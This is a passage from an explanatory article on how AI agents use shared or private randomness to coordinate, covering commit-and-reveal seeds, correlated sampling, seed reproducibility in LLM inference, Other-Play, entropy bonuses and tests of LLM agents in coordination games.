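They can prevent this by combining contributions. For example, each agent could name a number from 0 to 99, with the last two digits of the total becoming the seed. If at least one agent draws its number uniformly at random and keeps it secret until the others have chosen, all 100 seeds are equally likely, whatever numbers the others choose. Identical copies must use private randomness to draw their numbers, because otherwise an outsider with another copy could predict the total.

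The last agent to name a number could choose it to produce the seed it wants. A commit-and-reveal procedure prevents this:

1. Each agent draws its number and a long random string.
2. It publishes a hash of the two. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse.
3. Once all the hashes are public, each agent reveals its number and string.
4. Everyone checks that these match the hashes, then adds up the numbers.

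The long string is necessary because there are only 100 possible numbers. Without it, anyone could compute all 100 hashes and look up the answer.

The last agent to reveal its number can still work out the seed before the others, and may refuse to continue if it loses the draw. If the agents then start again, an agent that would win half the draws can raise its chance to 3/4 by refusing once. To discourage this, the agents can agree beforehand that anyone who refuses gets the worst task.

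A public beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, is simpler to use. The agents agree on a future time and use the number published then. They have to trust the beacon's operator, though several organisations can run a beacon jointly so that no single one controls the result.

A beacon is good enough for dividing tasks fairly, but it is useless against an opponent who can read it before acting. Brice and colleagues prove this by noting that at least one value of the public number must give the team a result at least as good as its average across all values, so the team would lose nothing by always acting as if that value had appeared. Against such an opponent, the team can combine the beacon's number with a secret key it chose before the number was published. The opponent can't compute the resulting seed, and nobody on the team could have chosen the key to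 produce a particular one.

### Sharing bad luck

When agents share a seed, an unlucky draw affects all of them. Suppose ten agents use coin tosses to choose between two methods, only one of which works. On average, five agents succeed, whether they toss private coins or share one. But all ten fail half the time with a shared coin, compared with about once in 1,000 runs with private coins.

Private coins are therefore much safer when one success is enough, for example when all the agents are looking for the same bug. If the job needs all ten agents to succeed, a shared coin is better, because they all succeed half the time, compared with about once in 1,000 runs with private coins.

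A shared seed can also leak, because the agents have to receive it in advance and keep it secret until they act. In the game with two doors, an opponent who has the seed always blocks the door the robots choose, and they score 0. They would also score 0 with private coins if the opponent learned the result of either robot's toss, since blocking that robot's door is enough. But each robot can toss its coin at the last moment, so there is nothing to steal beforehand, and they score 1/4 on average. If the opponent gets the seed with probability L, the robots score (1 − L)/2 on average, so the shared seed is better than private coins only if L is below 1/2. If three robots all have to use the same door, they score only 1/8 with private coins, so the shared seed is better if L is below 3/4.

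## Do agents with the same seed make the same choice?

Two agents with a shared seed draw the same random numbers, but they pick the same action only if they turn those numbers into actions in the same way. Identical copies do, whereas agents that run different models, read slightly different prompts or use different chips usually assign slightly different probabilities to each action. Two such agents can draw the same number and still choose different tasks.

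Suppose agent 1 picks tasks A, B and C with probabilities p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and agent 2 picks them with probabilities q = (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). If they draw independently, they agree 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 43 per cent of the time. If they share random numbers, they can agree up to 90 per cent of the time, depending on how they use the numbers.

### Two ways to turn random numbers into a choice

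The first method uses cumulative intervals, the stretches of the line from 0 to 1 described earlier. The agent draws one number u and picks the first option i for which

p₁ + p₂ + … + pᵢ > u

Suppose both agents use the same random number u, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Agent 1 chooses task A if u is below 0.6, and agent 2 chooses it if u is below 0.5. Above those thresholds, both choose B up to 0.9 and C beyond that. They disagree only when u falls between 0.5 and 0.6, so they agree 90 per cent of the time.

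The second method is a race. Every option i gets its own random number uᵢ between 0 and 1, which the agent turns into a finishing time:

tᵢ = −ln(uᵢ) / pᵢ

The agent picks the option with the shortest time. Doubling an option's probability halves its time, and option i wins with probability exactly pᵢ. Software often computes the same winner in another form, the Gumbel-max trick, by picking the option with the largest value of

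zᵢ + T gᵢ, where gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the option's score and T is the sampling temperature. The noise gᵢ follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

Two draws show how a race can go:

| Shared numbers for A, B, C | Agent 1's times | Agent 2's times | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.31, 0.50 | 0.59, 3.90, 6.93 | 0.71, 2.93, 6.93 | A and A |
| 0.40, 0.55, 0.50 | 1.53, 1.99, 6.93 | 1.83, 1.49, 6.93 | A and B |

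Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, give the exact probability that two agents agree in a race:

agreement = Σⱼ 1 / Σᵢ max(pᵢ/pⱼ, qᵢ/qⱼ)

The outer sum covers every option j that both agents might pick. Both agents pick j only if j wins both races. Another option i is more likely to beat j in the race where i is more probable relative to j, so the formula takes the larger of the two ratios. In the example, the three terms are 1/2, 3/10 and 1/11, which add up to about 0.89.

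The race also limits which disagreements can occur. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) shows that, with the random numbers held fixed, the winner changes only if some other option becomes more probable relative to it. Agent 2 gives B a higher probability than agent 1 does, and neither of the other tasks becomes more probable relative to B, so agent 2 picks B whenever agent 1 does.

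### How much agreement is possible?

Both agents can pick option i together at most min(pᵢ, qᵢ) of the time. In the example, these minimums add up to 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. The total is always 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here d is 0.1. No method can make the agents agree more often than 1 − d while each keeps its own probabilities.

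Reaching that limit for every pair of distributions would require the agents to compare their probabilities. Without communication, they can still guarantee agreement of at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), or 0.82 in the example. Holenstein (2007), in *Parallel Repetition*, a paper on games whose players cannot communicate, used intervals for the case where both distributions are identical and the following procedure when they differ:

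1. The shared seed produces a random option, with all options equally likely, and a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Each agent takes the option if its own probability for that option is larger than the number.
3. An agent that has not taken an option repeats the process with the next pair.

With three tasks, both agents take the option on a given draw with probability 0.9/3, and at least one does with probability 1.1/3. So on the first draw where either agent takes the option, both take it with probability 0.9/1.1, the guaranteed 0.82. If only one takes it, the other keeps drawing and may still choose the same option, which raises the total probability that they match to 0.89.

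That equals the race's result here, but Daliri and colleagues prove that the race never does worse than this kind of procedure and often does better. If one agent chooses evenly between A and B and the other chooses evenly among all three tasks, the race makes them agree 2/3 of the time, the highest possible rate, while the accept-or-reject procedure makes them agree 7/12 of the time. With only two options, the race's agreement rate is always 1 − d.

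Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues (2016), in *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling*, prove that no method without communication can improve on the guarantee for every pair of distributions. Daliri and colleagues give a shorter argument for some values of d. For d = 1/2, it involves three agents choosing among tasks A, B and C. One never picks A, one never picks B and one never picks C, and each splits its choices evenly between the other two tasks. The distributions of any two agents are at distance 1/2. The three agents can't all pick the same task, whatever the shared numbers are, because each task has an agent that never picks it. At most one of the three pairs therefore agrees on any draw, so some pair agrees at most 1/3 of the time, which equals the guarantee of (1 − 1/2)/(1 + 1/2).

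A method designed for one special case can beat the guarantee. Bavarian and colleagues describe one by Rivest for two agents that each choose from a list, with every option on it equally likely. The two lists are the same length, share exactly one option, and together include every option. With three options on each list, the agents agree 1/3 of the time, compared with 1/5 under the standard procedure. They have to know in advance that their lists overlap in this way.

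For larger teams, comparing every agent with one imaginary agent gives a rough bound on how often all the agents agree. If ten agents are each within a distance of 0.001 of the imaginary agent's probabilities, each chooses differently from the imaginary agent at most 0.2 per cent of the time, so all ten agree at least 98 per cent of the time.

Agents that only need to match, and have no reason to vary their choices, could each take their most probable option (greedy decoding) instead of sampling. In the worked example they would always agree, because both prefer A. But if agent 1 gives A and B probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and agent 2 gives them 0.49 and 0.51, they never agree under greedy decoding. If they sample with a shared random number, using either method, they agree 98 per cent of the time, so sampling can be the safer way to match when the options are nearly tied.

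### When intervals fail

Intervals did slightly better than the race in the worked example, but the result depends heavily on the order in which each agent lists the options. If agent 2 lists the same tasks as C, B, A, then its interval for C is 0 to 0.1, its interval for B is 0.1 to 0.5, and A covers the rest. The agents then agree only when u is between 0.5 and 0.6, or 10 per cent of the time, which is far less often than with separate draws. Two agents that both hold p but list the tasks in opposite orders agree only 20 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent if they draw separately.

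Even when both agents use the same order, a small difference near the start of the list can misalign their choices for every file after it. Suppose agent 1 chooses evenly among files 1 to 100, and agent 2 among files 2 to 101. Their distributions are only 0.01 apart. Agent 1 picks file 50 when u is between 0.49 and 0.50, but agent 2 picks it when u is between 0.48 and 0.49. The ranges for every other file they share are offset by the same 0.01, so the agents never choose the same file.

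| Agreement | Worked example | Agent 2's list reversed | 100 files, shifted by one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws | 43% | 43% | 1% |
| Intervals | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Race | 89% | 89% | 98% |
| Upper limit (1 − d) | 90% | 90% | 99% |

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that this happens because moving probability between two options shifts every boundary between them. A first implementation relied on the mistaken assumption that intervals in a fixed order always reach the upper limit.

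The race avoids this only if each random number belongs to a named option. If the software assigns numbers by list position, two agents with different lists will give the same option different numbers. A developer can prevent this by computing each option's number from the seed and the option's name.

Under intervals, tiny differences in probability across a language model's thousands of unlikely tokens add up and move the boundaries of the likely ones. *Gumbel Substitution* (2026) compared a program that generates text with another that trains the model on that text. The average distance between their probabilities was about 0.012 at the positions tested. With shared random numbers, the two programs chose different tokens 3.7 per cent of the time under intervals and 1.6 per cent under the race. When the model's weights used a coarser number format, the rates were 8.1 and 3.9 per cent.

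The race also works between quite different models. Daliri and colleagues compared Gemma models with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, token by token, repeating each draw 20,000 times. The two often agreed almost as frequently as their probabilities allowed. The researchers were studying speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check, but the two models could equally be partner agents.

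### Seeding every token

The simplest way to share a seed is to set it for the whole reply, so both agents use the same random numbers for their first token, their second token and so on. This works only while they write the same text.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a fixed seed leads to the same token when the hardware or software changes. The aim was to find a way to check that a company is running the model it advertises. A "provider" wrote replies of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 prompts at temperature 1. A "verifier" then read each reply and worked out which token it would have chosen at each position with the expected seed. The verifier always ran vLLM on an H200 GPU. The table shows how often its tokens matched the provider's.

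| What differed for the provider | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| An A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Four H200s sharing the work | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| HuggingFace's software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| A different seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

The paper describes the match as over 98 per cent, which is true of the two 8B models but not of every Qwen3-30B-A3B set-up. Even with a different seed, most tokens matched, because a language model often assigns one next token a much higher probability than the others.

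The verifier read the provider's text, so every comparison began from identical words. The rates therefore indicate how soon two agents writing separately would first diverge, not how similar their finished texts would be.

The spread of the results for the two 8B models suggests a match rate of about 99.3 per cent before rounding. If mismatches were independent, two agents would write the same first 100 tokens about half the time, the same first 300 about 12 per cent of the time, and the same first 1,000 less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Copies that receive the same prompt and run on batch-invariant software avoid these mismatches because their probabilities are identical.

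After their outputs first differ, the agents condition on different texts, and the random numbers they share may no longer be used for the same choices. If agent 1 uses one extra word, the number that selects its task may select a comma for agent 2. By the time both name a task, they may be little more likely to agree than if they had used separate seeds.

The race can slow this drift. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024), Llama 3 8B generated texts again after a change to their input, reusing the same random numbers. The new texts were fewer edits away from the originals when the model sampled with the race than when it sampled with intervals.

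The programs must also use the seed in the same way. According to Karvonen and colleagues, vLLM runs a Gumbel race, while HuggingFace's software, among others, uses intervals. Two agents with the same seed and the same probabilities could therefore still choose almost independently. For their comparison, they had to reproduce vLLM's sampling procedure inside HuggingFace's software. They recommend that providers of open models adopt a common procedure.

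### What a seed setting promises

The seed settings of vLLM, SGLang and OpenAI described earlier can, at best, make a repeated request give the same result. They don't ensure that two different models, or two companies' servers, make the same choice from one seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that when someone else runs the service, a seed usually can't remove the effects of batching, numerical precision or routing.

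### One shared draw for the decision

A developer can avoid most of these problems by leaving the agents' wording unseeded and using shared randomness only for the decision itself:

1. The agents start with an agreed list of named options, such as tasks A, B and C.
2. Each agent reasons in its own words and arrives at a probability for each option.
3. The developer's software computes a random number for each option from the shared seed, the number of the decision and the option's name.
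4. The software runs the race with each agent's probabilities and returns the winner.

Differences in wording now matter only if they change the probabilities. If the agents' distributions are 0.01 apart at each of 20 decisions, they agree on all 20 at least 67 per cent of the time, or at least 82 per cent if every decision has only two options. A mismatch at one decision doesn't change the random numbers used for the next. Because the developer's software makes the draw, the agents can run on any provider's servers, even if the provider offers no seed setting.

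The short list is essential in practice. Software could in principle treat each complete text as one option and run one race among them all, but Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *Stability is Stable* (2023) notes that all known methods for this kind of shared sampling take exponential time in the worst case.

Agents that divide work by shuffling a list with a shared seed must also start with the same list. If agent 1 doesn't know about the task at the top of the shuffled list, it takes the next one, which is agent 2's.

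A shared draw does little to coordinate agents that have already settled on different actions. Suppose each agent reasons with private randomness, and one ends up 99 per cent sure of A and the other 99 per cent sure of B. The total variation distance between their distributions is 0.98, so even with a shared random number they can agree at most 2 per cent of the time if each keeps its own probabilities. This matters in practice because models often become nearly certain of one action as they reason.

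The developer can instead fix the probabilities in advance by putting the same random number and threshold rule (described earlier) in both agents' prompts. The agents then have identical distributions and disagree only if one misapplies the rule. In this case, intervals work as well as the race.

If the agents can exchange a short message, they can reach the upper limit of 1 − d, or come as close as they like if they have to round their probabilities. In Daliri and colleagues' method, agent 1 draws a task and sends agent 2 the task's name and the probability p it gave that task. Agent 2, which gives the same task probability q, accepts with probability q/p, or always if q is larger than p. In the worked example, agent 2 accepts A five times in six and always accepts B or C, so the two agree 90 per cent of the time. When it refuses A, it takes B, the only task to which it gives a higher probability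 than agent 1 does.

Agent 2 rejects agent 1's choice only to preserve its own probabilities. If the job doesn't depend on those probabilities, agent 2 can copy agent 1's choice, and the two will always match.

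## Should agents from different developers be random or predictable?

Agents from different developers often meet without a shared random seed, a way to exchange messages or any earlier agreement. Making each agent deterministic does not ensure that they coordinate, because when a job has several equally good conventions, each developer's agent may consistently follow a different one.

Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which both agents receive the same payoff:

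| | Agent 2: action 1 | Agent 2: action 2 | Agent 2: action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: action 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: action 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: action 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A developer would usually train agents for such a game by self-play, where an agent learns by playing with a copy of itself. Early in training, the agents happen to lean slightly towards action 1 or action 2. This makes that action more rewarding for the partner, so the lean grows until both agents always choose that action. Every run produces a team that earns 2, but about half the runs settle on action 1 and half on action 2.

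Cross-play pairs agents from separate runs. They earn 2 if their runs settled on the same action and −2 if not, so they average 0 over a large population. Tossing a coin between actions 1 and 2 doesn't help, because it also averages 0 whichever of the two the partner picks. An agent that always chooses action 3 earns 1 with every partner.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Each pair trained by self-play learns to swerve, but which side it learns is random, so robots from separate training runs crash half the time.

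### How badly trained agents clash

In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and score up to 25 points by playing the cards in the right order. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents by self-play, using several network designs and starting seeds. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partner from their own run and 2.52 with partners from other runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

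The gap can be even larger in bigger teams. In four-player Hanabi, one set of agents that Forkel and colleagues trained scored 24.59 with their own teammates and 0.31 with agents from other training runs. Every agent always took its most probable action, so sampling did not contribute to the low score.

A drop in score shows that agents relied on conventions, but not how much information the conventions carried. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) measures this by calculating how often a card would fail if its player knew only what the rules and hints literally reveal. In 425 games between people, cards failed 26 percentage points less often than this calculation predicts. For agents trained to read hints only literally, the difference was under 2 points. A developer who removes every convention to make agents compatible therefore gives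 up a lot of information.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues proposed a training method that discourages only conventions that strangers would have to guess. It relies on symmetries, which are ways of relabelling a game's actions, observations and states that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Swapping actions 1 and 2 is a symmetry of the game above, and swapping two colours is a symmetry of Hanabi.

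In Other-Play, the training program shuffles each agent's labels with a randomly chosen symmetry in every game. The agents look for the policies that maximise

E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two agents' policies, φ(π₂) is agent 2's policy after relabelling, and J is the team's expected payoff. E_φ averages over all symmetries φ with equal weight. If both agents always choose action 1, relabelling turns one agent's choice into action 2 half the time, so their average payoff is 0. Relabelling doesn't change action 3, which earns 1, so the agents learn to choose it. The relabelling ends with training, and the trained agents can be deterministic.

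In another example from Hu and colleagues, two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they earn 0.9 for one particular lever and 1 for any of the others. Without labels, the other nine are indistinguishable, so agents that aim for the full reward match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-Play picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that differs from the rest. This is less safe than action 3 in the earlier game, because it works only if the partner reasons the same way. A partner trained by self-play would pull one of the other nine, and both would earn nothing.

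In Hanabi, shuffling the colours raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged. Agents that also learned to predict which of their cards were playable scored 17.65 in cross-play without Other-Play and 22.07 with it. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with an earlier self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent.

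Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, which is easy to write for the colours in Hanabi but much harder for a job such as editing a large program. Forkel and colleagues note that a later method can learn symmetries, though only approximately and with no guarantee of finding them all.

Even with a complete list, several incompatible policies may tie for the top score. For example, in a repeated game with two identical levers, Other-Play gives the same score to "repeat after a success" and "switch after a success", so it does not solve the problem that Goyal and Janssen raised.

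Treutlein and colleagues prove that Other-Play becomes optimal for their formal version of the problem if all developers add the same rule for breaking such ties. But that rule is an arbitrary convention, and Other-Play was meant to work without one. Treutlein and colleagues also suggest that these ties may explain why Other-Play alone still left a gap of more than eight points between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi.

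Most cross-play experiments use one program and change only its random seed, whereas real developers would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) made 22 versions of Other-Play by varying details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule. They discarded 11 versions that played poorly even with their own partners, and tested the rest in Yokai, one of the games Forkel and colleagues used. Agents scored 4.89 on average with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

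This result is encouraging for developers who agree to use Other-Play and start from the same list of symmetries. It is weaker evidence about developers who work independently, because one team wrote all the versions and tested them in a single game. Agents trained by different methods could still fail to coordinate.

### Random in training, deterministic in use

Forkel and colleagues found a way to get compatible agents without listing any symmetries. It is the method described earlier: a large bonus for randomness during training, then deterministic play. The bonus, which many training programs already include at a much smaller size, is α times the entropy of the agent's action probabilities:

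entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy is zero for a deterministic policy and largest for a uniform one.

The three-action game shows why a large bonus can work. Once training has settled, the agent's probabilities follow the softmax formula for sampling temperature, with each action's expected payoff as its score and α in place of the temperature. If the partner favours action 1 over action 2 by a small margin d, action 1 earns 4d more than action 2. When α is small, the agent favours action 1 by more than its partner does, and the two agents strengthen each other's preference until it becomes a convention. When α is large, the agent favours action 1 by less than its partner does, and the preference fades. According to the formula, the change between these outcomes occurs at an α of about 1.1, and Forkel and colleagues found it between 1.0 and 1.2 in their experiment.

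At α = 1.2, the agents settle on probabilities of about 0.28, 0.28 and 0.44 for the three actions. They earn 0.69 on average, because 31 per cent of the time both pick from the first two actions, which earns them nothing on average. But action 3 is now the most probable in every run, and when the agents always take it, they earn 1 with their own partner or any other.

Forkel and colleagues prove that every Dec-POMDP with finitely many states, actions and steps has a threshold for α above which training leads to the same joint policy from any starting point. That policy also treats symmetrical options alike. Agents from separate runs therefore do as well together as with the partners they trained with.

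The proof assumes that the policy is a table with separate scores for each possible history, and that training follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Real training uses neural networks, noisy estimates and larger steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered noisy steps, but that part of the proof contained a mistake. Forkel and colleagues still expect the result to hold for noisy steps.

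The theorem covers a bonus that rewards randomness only in the current choice. If the bonus also counts randomness in later choices, agents have a reason to steer towards situations with many options. Suppose a payoff of 2 in the three-action game led to an extra round with ten worthless actions. The agents would then coordinate on action 1 or action 2 to reach that round, and a larger bonus would strengthen the convention it was supposed to prevent.

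**Hanabi and Overcooked.** The table compares a small bonus (α = 0.01) with a large one (α = 0.05, or 0.08 for five players). All agents took their most probable action when tested.

| Hanabi players | Small bonus, self-play | Small bonus, cross-play | Large bonus, self-play | Large bonus, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
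| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The two-player cross-play score beat the previous record of 24.30, which had required a specialised method. The scores are averages over four or five runs each. Much depends on luck with the small bonus, and a second batch of four two-player runs with α = 0.01 averaged only 22.78 in cross-play.

Developers wouldn't have to agree on an exact value of α. Two-player agents trained with different bonuses worked together almost perfectly if both bonuses were large enough and fairly close in size. Agents without memory needed much larger bonuses than agents with memory, perhaps because they depend more on specialised conventions to communicate.

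In Overcooked, cross-play scores after the switch could keep improving as α rose to 0.50, whereas earlier work had used at most 0.1. Too large a bonus can still make an agent play badly. With α = 0.10 and certain other training settings, two-player Hanabi agents were perfectly compatible but scored only 10 to 15 points.

### Games where the recipe fails

A large bonus stops agents from choosing arbitrarily between symmetrical options, but it doesn't make them avoid those options. In a matching game with three actions, for example, agents earn 3 for matching on action 1 or action 2, and 2 for matching on action 3. With a partner that chooses almost evenly among the three, actions 1 and 2 have higher expected payoffs than action 3, so the agents favour those two. By the end of training, each agent has settled on one of them, and agents trained separately match half the time and earn 1.5 on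 average. They would earn 2 by always choosing action 3, the policy Other-Play selects.

The recipe can also fail when a good plan needs a reliable partner. In the game of Cat and Dog, Alice sees a pet that Bob can't see. She can turn on a light for him or leave it off without reducing the team's payoff. She can also show him the pet, which does reduce the payoff, or end the game for a payoff of 1. If she doesn't end the game, Bob can guess the pet, which gains the team 10 if he is right and loses it 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess, for a payoff of 1.

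The pair can earn 10 if both players take "light on" to mean "cat", or if both take it to mean "dog". Strangers have no basis for choosing between these conventions, so their best plan is for Alice to show Bob the pet. If showing the pet reduces the reward by 3, the pair earns 7. Training with a large bonus produces this plan.

If showing the pet reduces the reward by 8, the plan still earns 2, which is better than ending the game. But if Bob always guesses, he has to be right more than 95 per cent of the time for showing the pet to be better than ending the game, and an agent trained with a large bonus is too random to be right that often. Alice therefore learns to end the game. With a smaller bonus, the agents use an arbitrary light signal instead, so no value of α produces the best plan. Yokai, where compatible agents played very poorly, may have the same problem on a larger scale.

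### Language models and "natural" conventions

Language models have read many of the same texts, which might give agents from different developers shared conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Cat and Dog in which showing the pet costs 5 and Bob gets 0.5 for declining to guess. Showing the pet guarantees a payoff of 5, so if Bob always guesses, Alice should rely on the light only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that he will interpret it as she intends.

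The agents ran at temperature zero and were prompted to aim for a high score with independently made partners. Different models still chose conflicting conventions. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" for the cat, a choice it acknowledged was arbitrary in its reasoning but then defended as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "light on" to mean the dog, called this the natural convention, and never considered declining to guess. Gemini's consistency helped it coordinate with itself but not with the other models.

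Other models had no usable convention. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for either pet, so Bob could not infer the pet from it, and two copies of the model averaged −0.75. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best policy for strangers. They showed the pet as Alice and declined to guess as Bob when they saw only the light.

GPT-5.2 showed the pet in about 75 per cent of cases under the ordinary prompt. This fell to about 5 per cent when the prompt added that the other player was an identical copy. Signalling with the light can make sense between copies, since they earn 10 if both follow the same convention. But GPT-5.2 now turned the light on regardless of which pet it saw, so it gave up the guaranteed 5 without gaining a working signal.

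Newer models have not consistently done better. GPT-5.6 Sol showed the pet in only 6 to 11 per cent of cases. For Claude Opus 5, the figure rose from 0 to 74 per cent as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, did worse with more reasoning because it more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist.

Hayler and colleagues also asked models to write a program that plays both roles, then paired Alice from one program with Bob from another. The table shows the average payoffs in Cat and Dog.

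| Model that wrote the program | Both roles from one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

Each model wrote only six programs, so the middle column is based on just a few pairs. The pattern is still similar to that of the three-action game. A program works almost perfectly with itself, but programs by different models do no better on average than guessing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini chose their conventions consistently, but their choices were not consistent with those of other developers' models.

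Many programs used alphabetical order, with "cat" before "dog". Some paired this with "off" before "on", and others with "on" before "off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language of the prompt, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Labels help when they suggest only one answer. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, and those by different models earned 9.5 out of 10. A method that ignores labels would have taken the safe option, worth 8. But labels can also draw a model away from the higher payoff. In a game where one lever paid slightly more and another carried a big red arrow, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, whereas Gemini 3 Pro chose the higher payoff.

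### A shared principle and its cost

Developers who can't agree on a convention for every game may still be able to agree on a general rule. Hayler and colleagues wrote one under which an agent avoids any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, or on a division of roles that could as well be reversed. They added it to the prompts of four models and paired the models in every combination. Each pair earned exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Without the rule, the pairs' average scores ranged from −1 to 7.

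The rule lowers scores more when agents meet repeatedly. One test had ten rounds of a similar game, with coloured levers instead of the pets and shapes instead of the light. Agents that always reveal the answer score 50. Suppose Alice instead picks an arbitrary signal and keeps it, while Bob guesses its meaning in the first round and corrects himself if he is wrong. They average 0 in the first round and score 10 in each of the other nine, for an average total of 90. Without the rule, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast agents averaged 96 and pairs of GPT-5.2 agents averaged 83. With the rule, both averages fell to 50 because the agents took the safe option in every round.

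The rule also doesn't help when agents have to take different roles. In another game, two agents cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Without the rule, about 14 per cent of Grok's games appear to have ended in a collapse. With it, the bridge didn't collapse, but 30 per cent of games failed because each agent waited for the other to go first. On DivvyBench, Yuan and colleagues found that the rule also made agents worse at taking targets together.

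Hayler and colleagues prefer too little coordination to a disastrous clash, which is reasonable when agents meet only once and the stakes are high. But over ten rounds, if a mistake loses 10 points and a working signal gains 5 in every later round, cautious agents miss out on far more points than they save by avoiding mistakes. A better rule would let agents choose arbitrarily when they can see the result and have enough rounds left to benefit from it.

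### Where the randomness belongs

Randomness in training is most useful when agents will meet strangers and the game offers an option that doesn't depend on a convention. Developers can shuffle the game's symmetries if they know them, or otherwise try a range of entropy bonuses. With either method, the finished agent can usually take its most probable action. Developers should test this deterministic version in cross-play, because removing the randomness can turn a near-tie into a new arbitrary convention.

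In deployment, private randomness helps when no option stands out, no safe option exists and the agents can try again. If strangers are paired and each always picks the same one of two unlabelled options, half of the pairs never match. An agent can avoid this by following the earlier rule of choosing at random until the first success and then keeping that choice. This works whether its partner has a fixed choice or follows the same rule.

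Hayler and colleagues cite a video of two Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other go first. Random delays, like those in early Ethernet networks, would eventually let one go first. But if two agents have only one try, and each picks randomly between two unlabelled options, their choices will match half the time, the same rate as with arbitrary fixed choices.

If developers can publish a convention, their agents need no randomness to find it or follow it. The Hanabi players whom Fukushima and Puphal studied belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so a hint between players who have learned the same system can convey more than its literal meaning. Developers can likewise publish a data format, a rule for which agent gives way, or a fixed order for claiming tasks.
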